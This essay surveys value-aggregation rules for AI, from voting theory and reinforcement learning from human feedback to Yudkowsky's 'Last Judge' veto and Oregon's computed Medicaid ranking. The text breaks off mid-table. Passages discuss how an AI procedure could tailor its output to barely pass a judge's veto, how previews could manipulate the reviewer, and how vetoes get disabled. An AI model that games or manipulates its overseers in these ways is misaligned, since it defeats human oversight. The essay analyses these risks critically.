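# Who may inspect and veto the outputs of value-aggregation procedures for AI

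## Why someone has to choose, and what powers they could have

A value-aggregation procedure is a rule that turns the values or preferences of many people into one ranking, goal or set of instructions. Every election uses one, and developers of artificial intelligence need one whenever a single system acts on many people who want different things from it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that once an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it (getting it to behave as people want) becomes a problem of social choice, the field that studies how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Different procedures can give different answers for the same people, so someone has to choose the procedure. Someone may also get the right to inspect its answer and veto it.

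Seven colleagues aggregate their preferences when each names a restaurant for lunch and they all go to the one named most often. If each instead ruled out the places they can't stand, they might well eat somewhere else.

An extrapolation procedure is a rule for predicting what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

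Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation because Fred would agree at once if somebody explained it to him. At medium distance, Fred would need long education and argument before he agreed. At long distance, the present Fred would find the predicted wish incomprehensible. A designer can also combine the two kinds of procedure by predicting what each person would want and then aggregating the predictions. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would do this for all of humankind.

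Developers already aggregate values, though *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that they often do it unintentionally. The standard method for shaping a language model's behaviour after its first training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark the better answer in each of many pairs. The developer then trains a second model to give every answer a score r, fitted so that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Finally, the developer trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. If people disagree, the scores combine their conflicting preferences into one ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theorem that, with complete data and no restriction on the scores, this ranking is exactly the one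 produced by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn rival.

A five-person example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how a step in preparing the data can change the winner even when everyone's rankings stay the same. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Counting every pairwise preference gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five put blue first. Many developers first replace each split verdict with the majority's verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, named after Copeland, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so blue wins under this rule.

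### Three groups, three policies, three winners

Suppose an AI is to allocate water during a drought in a region with 45 city residents, 35 farmers and 20 people in villages downstream. There are three candidate policies. Policy A supplies the city first, Policy B divides the water according to present use, and Policy C guarantees every household a minimum and then divides the rest. Each group scores, from 0 to 10, how well its members would live under each policy.

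| Group | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 city residents | A, B, C | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 35 farmers | B, C, A | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 villagers | C, B, A | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Plurality voting counts only first choices. A gets 45 votes, B gets 35 and C gets 20, so A wins.

The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. B wins with 45 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 135 points, followed by A with 45 × 2 = 90 and C with 35 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 75.

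A rule that protects the worst-off group selects the policy whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 1 under A, 3 under B and 5 under C, so it selects C.

Nobody changed their mind between these three counts, and each winner has a respectable case. More people put A first than any other policy, B is nobody's last choice, and no group scores C below 5. The third rule needs more information than the other two, because rankings alone don't show which group is worst off. The scores have to mean the same thing for a farmer as for a villager, and somebody has to vouch that they do. If the villagers had given B a 7 and C an 8, their ranking would be the same, but B would win under this rule.

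The rule is also only one of the choices involved. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) separates three: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). If the villagers in the water example have no standing, C loses under all three rules. Baum illustrates measurement with an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and either could be said to reflect her real view.

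Extrapolating people's values requires more choices, such as whether to imagine people reflecting alone or in groups, and for how long. It also may not improve the answer. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

Seth Baum thinks the AI could not make these choices itself, because any process for deciding who counts must begin with some people already counting. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) conclude more generally that picking an aggregation procedure is a moral decision, not a neutral technical step. Even if the AI follows written principles, someone still has to decide whose principles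 to include and which takes priority when two conflict.

There is also no best procedure to find. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure that uses only people's rankings can meet five conditions together. *Arrow's Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) lists them: the procedure must accept any combination of rankings, always return a ranking without cycles, follow unanimous preferences, never let one person's preferences win automatically, and order any two options solely by how people order those two. Choosing a procedure by vote doesn't solve the problem, because the voters need a procedure for that vote. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports that 22 voting specialists who met to elect the best voting rule first had to adopt a rule for their own election.

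The water example shows how plurality voting fails the last of Arrow's conditions. Suppose the villagers move C from first place to last. They still prefer B to A, and no one else's ranking changes. But the villagers' first choice is now B, so B beats A by 55 votes to 45. The group's order of A and B has reversed because the villagers changed their opinion of C. Arrow's theorem does not imply that all procedures are equally bad. It does not apply to a procedure that uses comparable scores, though such a procedure requires a way to obtain those scores.

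Computer scientists have tried to automate the choice of rule as well. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the voters at random into two halves, running every candidate rule on both, and adopting the rule whose two results disagree least. This sensibly favors rules that do not depend much on who was asked. Somebody must still supply the list of acceptable rules and decide that consistency is what matters. A rule that returned the same ranking whatever people said would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues have to exclude it themselves.

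### Four powers over a result

Suppose the developer runs the Borda count, gets policy B, and shows it to a reviewer before the AI starts work. The reviewer could have any of four powers.

Inspection is the right to see a procedure's output, and perhaps its workings, before the output takes effect. Inspection alone can't block the output, but an inspector who notices the villagers' score of 3 can tell the villagers in time for them to complain.

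A veto is the right to refuse the output, without the right to change it or write another. Its value depends heavily on the fallback, meaning what happens after a refusal. If the existing water authority carries on, refusing B does little harm. If refusal leaves nobody allocating water in a drought, the holder will accept almost any output. If the developer responds to a refusal by running another procedure, a patient holder who wants C can effectively choose the policy with only a veto, by refusing A when plurality voting produces it, refusing B when the Borda count does, and accepting C when a later procedure produces it.

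Amendment is the right to change the output before it takes effect. An amender could raise the villages' share under B and leave everything else alone, which is often what a sensible critic would want. The same right would let a dishonest amender rewrite B to favour a friend's farm. Under a fixed fallback, a dishonest veto-holder can at worst let a bad output through or force the fallback, so people can know the limit of the damage in advance, but amendment has no such limit.

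The fourth power is choosing among candidates. The holder receives A, B and C and picks one. This is stronger than a veto because the holder can bring about an option they prefer as well as block one they dislike. But somebody else writes the list, and if it contained only A and B, that person would already have decided most of what matters to the villagers.

Developers can also write a refusal into the procedure itself. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives rules that maximise total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any individual or group. In the water example, weighting the scores by group size gives totals of 495 for A, 690 for B and 555 for C, so B wins if there is no limit. If no group may score below 4, B is excluded and C wins. If the minimum is 3, B wins again. The choice of limit can therefore change the winner, and *Pluralistic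 Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly recommends that researchers report who defines such limits and whether they burden some populations more than others. Whoever sets a built-in limit decides in advance which outputs will be refused, so no one makes that decision when the procedure runs.

### Judging the procedure or judging the output

Approving a rule and approving the policy it leads to are different jobs, and a body that is good at one may be poor at the other. A person can approve the rule "protect the worst-off group" without knowing that it leads to policy C, or look at policy C and approve it without caring which rule led there.

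The main reason to judge procedures, and to do so early, is that people who already know which rule favours them will tend to find that rule the fairest. Berker and colleagues similarly argue that a formal method of picking rules can stop a powerful actor, such as an incumbent seeking re-election, from changing the rules for their own benefit.

A procedure that looks fair can still produce a terrible result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried that large parts of humanity may have base or evil preferences, which an accurate count would then reproduce. Mistakes in the data or the code are a more ordinary danger. Someone who inspects the output might catch either problem.

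It is hard to choose a standard for judging outputs. A judge who refuses whatever offends their own values has replaced everyone else's values with their own, which is what aggregation was supposed to prevent. Baum describes the underlying circularity: the claim that consulting many people gives better results requires some notion of "better", which cannot come from the results of the same consultation. A judge could instead refuse only outputs that nearly everybody would recognise as a disaster or a malfunction. That works reasonably well for short-distance extrapolations, where the people concerned could confirm the prediction themselves. It is much harder for long-distance ones, because a predicted wish that no living person understands may be wisdom or a bug, and the two could look alike from the outside.

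### Three designs and three tests

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of decision-makers currently make most of the important design choices in AI centrally. There are three main alternatives for who could hold the powers described above.

A single decider is one person with the right to inspect, veto or choose, who can act quickly and has nobody else to blame. An expert panel is a small group appointed for its knowledge or standing. Its members can check one another and follow technical workings that most people could not. A deliberative assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lot, who learn about a question, discuss it and vote. They have no special knowledge at the start, but they resemble the people who will live with the result. These forms can also be combined, and Bachmann and colleagues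 suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide how much weight each group's preferences get.

Legitimacy has a normative and an empirical sense. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, and the evidence for this is how it got its power and whether the people affected had a say in that. It is legitimate in the empirical sense if people accept that it has this right. Evidence for or against their acceptance includes surveys, referendums, lawsuits and refusal to comply.

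A body is captured when a party it was meant to judge or be independent of controls its decisions. An observer can look at who appoints, pays and briefs the members, then check whether members with ties to an interested party vote differently from those without them. A difference is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove capture, because people often form ties to groups they already agreed with.

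Quality of decision concerns two kinds of error: false approvals, which let bad outputs through, and false rejections, which block good ones. Later events expose some false approvals, as when a body has to withdraw something it passed. False rejections are harder to find because a blocked output usually leaves no effects to observe. Where no later outcome will show whether a decision was right, an observer can give the same cases to two separate panels and see whether they agree. If they often disagree, the decisions depend on who sits on the panel, but agreement doesn't prove them right because both panels may make the same mistake.

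## One judge with a yes or no: Yudkowsky's Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky imagines a team of programmers who can give a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) any goal they like and must pick one. He thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed that the AI predict what humankind would want if people had some advantages they now lack, and act on whatever they would agree about.

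In the prediction, people know more, as Fred would if he learned which box held the diamond. They think faster, so they notice better ways of getting what they want. They influence one another over the years instead of each deciding alone. They also become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man he hates, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If the plan would horrify a less hateful Fred, the AI leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though he wants it today.

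"Coherent" means that the AI acts where people's predicted wishes strongly agree and leaves other matters open. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Besides a policy, the output might be a constitution, a legislature or a different AI, because Yudkowsky wanted people's extrapolated wishes to be able to replace his procedure with something better. A single launch could therefore settle how everyone makes decisions, and a mistake in it might last forever. As safeguards, the AI should shut down or call a programmer if its predictions are too uncertain or contradictory, and it should avoid anything people would predictably regret. But both safeguards depend on the AI predicting people correctly, and if it gets their wishes wrong, it will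 probably get their regrets wrong too.

### What the judge sees and answers

Yudkowsky considers having somebody look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts to act. The programmers could do this themselves, or they could appoint a Last Judge, "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", who sees where the AI expects to take the world and answers 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge may inspect and veto the output but may not amend it, and has no duty to review the code.

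Yudkowsky leaves most of the practical questions open, including how the programmers would find the judge, what form the preview would take and how long the judge would have. He calls the arrangement hard to set up safely and isn't sure it would be necessary.

Yudkowsky is clearer about why nobody should have more power than a yes or no. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which Yudkowsky accepted as a real possibility. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI beforehand, because he thought he would get at least three rights in ten wrong, and that imposing his own list on humanity would amount to taking over the world. He wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," so the most he would allow was a judge with a veto.

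The veto has a claim to legitimacy because, Yudkowsky argues, anyone may decline to do something or halt work they have already begun. The programmers can exercise that right by voting among themselves or can delegate it to a judge. But the argument supports a refusal much better than an approval. Programmers who stop their own project impose nothing on anybody, at least if the world then carries on as before. A judge who approves helps to start something irreversible that affects everyone, and nobody outside the project chose the judge. Any authority the approval has must come from the procedure having counted everyone's wishes.

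The judge might also face questions that can't be settled by being tolerant. Yudkowsky discusses an AI that follows each individual's extrapolated wishes separately, including those of infants. The AI might find that a six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult, since that plan comes from the parents and the genes. It might then turn the infant into something else. The judge would see grieving parents alongside sophisticated philosophical defences of what the AI had done to their children. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not answer all ten correctly.

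### Should the past have a veto over the future?

Yudkowsky's main doubt about the Last Judge is that people are bad at judging times other than their own. He asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People in 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 horrifying.

2. Some of what would have horrified them is an improvement.

3. A good future after superintelligence will differ from the present at least as much as 2000 differs from 1800.

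4. So something in a good future will horrify a present-day judge, and a judge who refuses whatever horrifies them will refuse good futures.

The first premise is easy to accept. Yudkowsky imagines defenders of slavery appalled that federal law had forced the opinion of a few whites on every state. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. With a veto, people in 1800 could have kept their society as it was, including slavery.

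The second premise is true by the standards of 2000, but people in 1800 would have disputed those standards. Yudkowsky replies that better-informed and more thoughtful versions of the people of 1800 would have agreed with us. Perhaps they would have, but then the argument relies on extrapolation giving the right answer, which is what the Last Judge is supposed to check.

On the third premise, Yudkowsky calls it guaranteed that something will horrify us, because things will get better. He suggests, among other possibilities, that humanity might abandon private property or upload everyone's mind to a computer whether they like it or not. Even if he is right that every good future contains a shock, a shocking future isn't necessarily good, since a disaster would shock the judge too. The argument works against a judge who treats their own horror as sufficient reason to refuse, but it has little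 force against one who refuses only when, say, the preview contains no people.

A judge who wants to go beyond gut reaction could ask the AI to explain why the shocking parts are good, but this is risky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page that Yudkowsky wrote with others, warns that a simulated future could contain material that directly manipulates the mind of whoever looks at it. A persuasive explanation might show that the judge's first reaction was parochial, or it might convince the judge without being right.

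Yudkowsky also has an opposing rule, which is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". He argues that good intentions don't prevent mistakes, and that parts that work separately can fail when combined. The programmers therefore shouldn't launch the AI irrevocably until they have verified that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether an AI works sensibly.

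This rule requires a check but does not say a human must perform it. If the programmers could establish that the AI was the better checker, they might no longer need a Last Judge. Yudkowsky hoped that a more developed theory would settle the question. But it is unclear how programmers could tell that an AI was better than they are at moral questions they can't answer themselves.

Arbital illustrates both worries with a hypothetical in which the ancient Greeks build an AI to carry out their extrapolated wishes. In one version, they look at the predicted future, see that it has no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. In the other, they refuse on principle to look, and an error they would have noticed turns their world into paperclips. The one-bit answer is meant to preserve most of people's ability to catch errors while limiting the temptation to overrule outcomes they merely dislike.

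### What one bit limits

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question, and choosing freely among n options takes log₂ n bits. With one output and a fixed fallback, the judge chooses between two results, which takes one bit whatever the judge's motives.

The limit disappears if the team keeps trying, as with the patient veto-holder in the water example. After a refusal, the programmers might switch to a different procedure, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). That figure counts only the three outputs; if the judge can also refuse them all, there are four possible results, or two bits. Yudkowsky would be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen tries, or four bits, and compares going through acceptable procedures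 to find one that suits you to gerrymandering.

Suppose one in ten plausible procedures produces a future that matches the judge's private tastes. A judge who gets one try has a 10% chance of seeing such a future. With three independent tries, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With sixteen, it is 81%, so a determined judge could steer the outcome toward those tastes fairly reliably.

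Repeated attempts weaken the check even when the judge is perfectly honest. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries at defining the procedure, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose flaws the judge couldn't see.

Arbital also suggests that if the judge answers 0, no other information should reach the programmers. If the judge could tell them what was wrong, they could adjust the procedure until the judge liked the result, so the judge would in effect be able to amend it. Arbital gives the example of a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This vividly illustrates withholding all other information, but it is a poor design because it gives the judge a powerful reason to answer 1. Even in a humane version, the programmers would know that something was wrong without knowing what to fix.

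Finally, a judge can influence the outcome without sending any signal. In the water example, suppose the procedure can predict that the reviewer will refuse any policy that scores the villagers below 4. A procedure designed to win approval could then offer a version of policy B in which the villagers score exactly 4. The reviewer answers yes, but the expected veto has already changed the policy. The villagers might welcome the change, but it means that the one-bit limit holds only if the AI ignores the judge while forming its answer.

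### A veto for donors

Yudkowsky ran into this last problem when he considered a different veto-holder. In a 2010 forum discussion, one participant was frightened by the idea of running the procedure on all of humanity, and doubted that they or the people they cared about would survive it. Yudkowsky replied that, besides the Last Judge, he was inclined to give a binary veto to the donors of the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where he worked. The AI would extrapolate the donors' combined wishes, weighting each donor by the share of income they gave or by some other measure of effort. When somebody joked about donors getting an inside track, he answered that they might be able to say no once, but could do nothing else.

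He acknowledged that the main procedure would need a change so that it didn't optimize for barely avoiding the donors' veto. Another participant raised a smaller difficulty, asking whether weighting by share of income would encourage people to lower their incomes so that the same donation would count for more.

Arbital later sets out a fuller version, with everyone who contributed to the project in place of the donors. It deals with the possibility that most of humanity would, even after extrapolation, accept a world where they had rights but could create and mistreat artificial people. The steps are:

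1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth, and deletes any concern people have about the check to come.

2. It separately extrapolates the contributors, weighted by contribution, and lets them vote the result up or down.

3. If they vote it down, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out those parts of people's wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power.

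4. The contributors vote on this second result. If they refuse it too, the AI shuts down safely and the team thinks again.

The contributors can therefore choose among three results, which amounts to about 1.6 bits. They could abuse this choice by refusing an acceptable first result because they expect to like the second one better. The design deals with this by removing such strategic thoughts from the extrapolated contributors, so that they ask only whether the first result is too horrible to allow. The programmers can't do the same to a living judge. They could conceal whether there will be a second try, but the judge would probably guess.

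Arbital defends the contributors' privilege on the grounds that fairness does not oblige people to run something they would regret having built. Like Yudkowsky's earlier argument about stopping one's own work, this explains only why contributors may refuse. A group weighted by contribution is a strange body to approve a future on behalf of people who contributed nothing. Its members have also shown commitment to the project through their money or effort, which is a reason to expect them to approve its results.

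### What a preview would tell the sponsors

Nick Bostrom discusses human review of an AI's plans, which he calls ratification, in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*. Before the acting AI starts work, the team would ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, what the acting AI is going to do. This preview could prevent an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom notes that sponsors who might agree to defer to the AI before knowing how they will fare could become less willing once they see their share.

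A single sealed answer would reduce this drawback, because the sponsors would learn only that the judge had approved. Yudkowsky, who had a similar concern, liked to ask what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI, and then follow it himself. He would want them to surround a Last Judge with safeguards so that they never discovered that everyone ends up an atheist and were not tempted to interfere.

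The AI researcher Katja Grace has made four replies to Bostrom. First, she thinks that if there is a substantial chance that the AI will destroy the world, the possibility that sponsors might demand a larger share is far too small a reason to give up an effective check. She also points out that keeping the sponsors ignorant means deceiving them into supporting something they would not support if they knew more, which weakens the project's claim that they agreed to it.

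Her second reply is that randomness could replace some of the ignorance. For instance, the preview might show that one sponsor will control a larger region than another, and a lottery would then decide which sponsor gets the larger one. This seems promising for resources that sponsors could swap, but it wouldn't help much if the preview showed that a sponsor's religion was going to disappear.

Third, and more important for the Last Judge, Grace doubts that human review can find the relevant flaws. If the team's values are so subtle that the AI has failed to learn them properly, the AI is also unlikely to be able to point out the parts of the future the team would object to. Review helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the AI has missed some details of people's values but can still identify every important place where the mismatch will show.

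The range is probably wider for crude failures. Any judge shown an accurate preview would notice that the world had become paperclips, and an oracle might understand people's objections well even if the programmers had given the acting AI a badly specified goal. Grace's reply is most convincing for subtle errors. A preview of the whole future would also be far too large for one person to look at, so the judge would see a selection, and whoever or whatever made it would have much of the judge's apparent power.

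Grace's fourth reply is that human oversight is feasible only while plenty of human labour is available for each AI. A programming team could watch one AI for a short time before it took control of the world, but people could not keep supervising trillions of AI agents, each smarter and faster than a person. The Last Judge fits the first case because the judge acts only once, but it offers no protection against anything that goes wrong afterwards.

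### How the veto could fail

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg argues that no version of a Last Judge makes it less urgent to work out which goal an AI should have, though he doesn't oppose adding one. He also assumes a different judge from Yudkowsky's. The AI extrapolates a person and gives the resulting mind the off switch, so the judge is more like the extrapolated donors than like a tolerant volunteer.

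The simplest failure is that the veto doesn't trigger because somebody implemented it badly. If the team launched only because it trusted the veto, then the veto helped cause the disaster. A veto held by an ordinary judge can fail this way too. There is no extrapolation to get wrong, but the preview may be false, or the judge may misunderstand it.

People may also remove the veto on purpose. Cederborg imagines reckless people with a goal that they consider objectively right and in which nobody has found a flaw. He notes that the people in charge at the end may not be the ones who worked out how to give the AI a goal. For example, *SIAI CV critique*, a response to Yudkowsky's proposal, predicts that the US Department of Defense will understand what a true AI from a small group would mean for national security and take over the project. The new owners could keep the AI and dismiss the judge,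 whether a person or a simulation.

Sensible people might do the same. In Cederborg's scenario, the veto stops one launch after another, and the team reasonably but wrongly concludes that the veto itself is probably broken. Meanwhile, a rival is close to launching an AI with a goal known to be terrible. The team switches the veto off and launches with a goal that looks fine so far, and each of these steps is defensible given what they know.

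This objection applies at least as strongly to a living judge whom the programmers have sealed off. If they receive only a 0, they can't tell whether the judge has seen a catastrophe or is squeamish about the future. A judge who could give reasons would be harder to dismiss, but giving reasons would restore the power to steer the outcome. The race also undermines Yudkowsky's assurance that if the programmers say no before the final launch, "humanity will be no worse off than before", because the alternative is the rival's AI. Yudkowsky expected careless teams to destroy everyone eventually, and he thought it might be better to press on despite accusations of gerrymandering than to give up and let humanity perish.

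Cederborg's remaining objections concern extrapolation. There are many ways to turn a person into an "improved" mind, and none is objectively correct. Suppose the programmers try to extrapolate Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so the procedure starts from something based on Steve's neurons that isn't really Steve. The resulting mind holds the switch in Steve's place. It is intelligent enough to understand the mistake and to know that it did not come from a human. It feels deeply uncomfortable about blocking anything humans have started, so it approves the launch, even though the real Steve has no such reluctance.

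Cederborg shows how a natural safeguard, requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it, could backfire. Suppose that extrapolating Steve could produce Dave, a mind that approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. The requirement strongly favours minds like Dave. Any sensible extrapolation of Steve might reject a procedure with that bias, and so fail the requirement. Dave would pass, so Steve's strong objection to minds like Dave could leave him with Dave as his representative.

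The requirement could also exclude the one judge who would have caught the problem. The programmers may have defined the AI's goal and the judge's extrapolation using the same mistaken assumption. A mind that spotted the mistake would refuse the goal, but it would also disapprove of its own origin, so the requirement would exclude it. Cederborg adds that the AI can't be expected to object, since its goal comes from these definitions.

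All of this applies to the extrapolated donors and contributors, but none of it applies directly to an ordinary judge, whose existence doesn't depend on a contestable procedure. Cederborg considers giving the real Steve a veto too, but thinks it wouldn't help, because Steve would not have joined the project if he saw what was wrong with the goal. That seems right if Steve reviews only the goal, but he has a better chance of noticing the problem if he sees what the goal leads to.

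Previewing an outcome can reveal a flaw that is easy to miss in the rules, such as one that Cederborg found in Bostrom's parliamentary model for combining people's wishes. In that model, imaginary delegates bargain on everyone's behalf, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the random dictator then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The other 99% would therefore rather let the 1% use all the world's resources as they pleased, as long as they did no harm. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random-dictator starting point. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably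 smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. Somebody previewing the result would probably notice the problem, because they would see a world run for the benefit of 1% of its inhabitants.

Cederborg also argues that a working veto could leave ordinary people worse off. Brakes prevent crashes, but they may also let a driver reach a place where something worse happens. Similarly, a judge might keep stopping malfunctions until the team finally builds an AI that pursues its intended goal exactly. If that goal includes hurting people, they might have been better off with a malfunction that killed them. The argument depends on the judge being better at noticing malfunctions than bad goals. This is plausible for both a living judge and an extrapolated one, because a malfunction tends to look bizarre, while a bad goal may come with a good justification.

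Whether the veto helps therefore depends partly on what the programmers do once they have it. Cederborg compares the veto to a seatbelt, which makes a sane driver safer but endangers one who believes it prevents all injury. A team that expects the Last Judge to catch its mistakes may spend less time looking for them, and the judge would then have worse futures to review.

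## A computed ranking overruled twice: Oregon's list of medical treatments

In the early 1990s, the state of Oregon gave eleven people far more power than Yudkowsky would have given a Last Judge. They computed a ranking of medical treatments from Oregonians' values, inspected it and rejected it. They then produced a different ranking and changed it by hand, but the federal government rejected that one.

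The ranking was for Medicaid, the health programme for poor Americans, which the states run and the federal government helps to fund. In 1987, Oregon's legislature moved Medicaid money from organ transplants to prenatal care. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) recounts that Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy, died that December after Medicaid would not pay for a bone marrow transplant. In 1989, the legislature decided to cover every legal resident below the poverty line, paying for this partly by covering fewer treatments. A new Health Services Commission would rank treatments from most to least important, the legislature would set a budget, and Medicaid would cover as many treatments as the budget allowed, starting from the top of the list.

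The governor appointed the commission's eleven members and the state senate confirmed them. The commission was an expert panel with some lay members: five physicians, four consumer representatives, a public health nurse and a social worker.

Oregon needed federal permission, so Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to evaluate the plan. Terdal (2024) later presented that evaluation and the federal refusal to the state legislature in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

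### Asking the public

The commission consulted Oregonians in three ways, including a telephone survey that Oregon State University ran in early 1990. The university made about 4,500 calls to complete 1,001 interviews, according to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the congressional evaluation. Respondents imagined having a health problem permanently and rated it from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). If someone rated the best possible health at 90 and trouble talking at 72, trouble talking counted as a loss of 0.18. The commission averaged these losses over all respondents and got 0.055 for wearing glasses, 0.215 for being overweight or having acne, and 0.560 for being in a bed or wheelchair under someone else's control.

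The commission also held twelve public hearings, where about 275 people testified. Many asked for particular services to rank high, but few named any that should rank low.

Finally, a non-profit called Oregon Health Decisions ran 47 community meetings for the commission. About 1,000 people came, about two-thirds of whom worked in health care. They discussed what mattered to them and sorted nine kinds of care into essential, very important and important. The organisers reported broad values the groups had agreed on, such as prevention, equity, cost-effectiveness and personal responsibility, but nobody tabulated the results of the sorting.

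### The formula

The commission paired each medical condition with a treatment, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix. Fifty volunteer groups of doctors and other practitioners then estimated patients' chances of death, perfect health and up to three states of illness after five years, with and without treatment.

Perfect health was worth 1 and death 0. A state of illness was worth 1 minus the losses from the survey. Multiplying each state's value by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected value. The net benefit, B, is the expected value with treatment minus the expected value without it. If C is the cost of treatment in dollars and D is the number of years the benefit lasts, the score is:

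C / (B × D)

The formula ranked treatments by the cost of one additional year of full health, from lowest to highest. Surgery for chronic middle-ear infections cost $1,500 and had a net benefit of 0.241 lasting 69 years, so each additional year of full health cost about $90.

The next two examples use invented costs and outcomes but real losses from the survey. A $200 course of acne treatment raises the chance of clear skin from 50% to 90% for five years. Acne's loss in the survey is 0.215, so the treatment's net benefit is 0.4 × 0.215 = 0.086, and a year of full health costs 200 / (0.086 × 5), or about $465.

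The other treatment is an $87,000 operation for a disease that otherwise kills everyone who has it. Eighty per cent of patients survive for 20 years, but they are always tired, which is a loss of 0.275 in the survey. The net benefit is 0.8 × 0.725 = 0.58, and a year of full health costs 87,000 / (0.58 × 20) = $7,500. The acne treatment therefore ranks far above the operation.

The arithmetic is correct. For the price of one operation, Medicaid could treat 435 people for acne, which by this measure produces 187 years of full health, while the operation produces 11.6. Someone who wants the operation to come first must either doubt the survey's numbers or believe that saving one person's life matters more than a larger total of small benefits.

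### Why the commission refused the first list

The commission released a list from this formula in May 1990. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, report that the list conflicted substantially with the judgement of every member, physician or not. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive, moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Perry and Hotze say the list might have led Medicaid to cover tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis.

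DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme for the state, conclude that such a formula can measure the cost of fixing a condition but not the importance of treating it. This isn't quite right, because the survey's losses were a measure of importance. But the formula gave no extra weight to saving a life or helping the people who were worst off.

Some of the survey's numbers were also wrong. Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma was scored as a loss of only 0.114, about half as bad as being overweight or having acne. Respondents had rated it only in combination with staying in hospital, being bedridden and needing help to eat. The commission subtracted their rating of those other problems, which left only what unconsciousness added to an already terrible state. An earlier survey in California had put the loss at 0.407. Also, 38% of Oregon's respondents gave some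 logically inconsistent answers, such as rating ear pain as better than the best possible health.

The commission chose to stop ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness, although it could have corrected these numbers, added a premium for saving lives and run the formula again.

### Categories, then moves by hand

For its next list, the commission sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories. Each member scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who might need it, and how essential it was to a basic package. The members discussed and revised their scores, then reordered some categories together. Treatments that prevent death from a sudden illness and bring full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that barely improve quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by net benefit,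 so the survey still had some influence.

The members then went through the list line by line and moved treatments they thought were in the wrong place. The legislature agreed to fund lines 1 to 587, which meant that some of these moves decided what Medicaid would cover:

| Condition and treatment | Line before | Line after |
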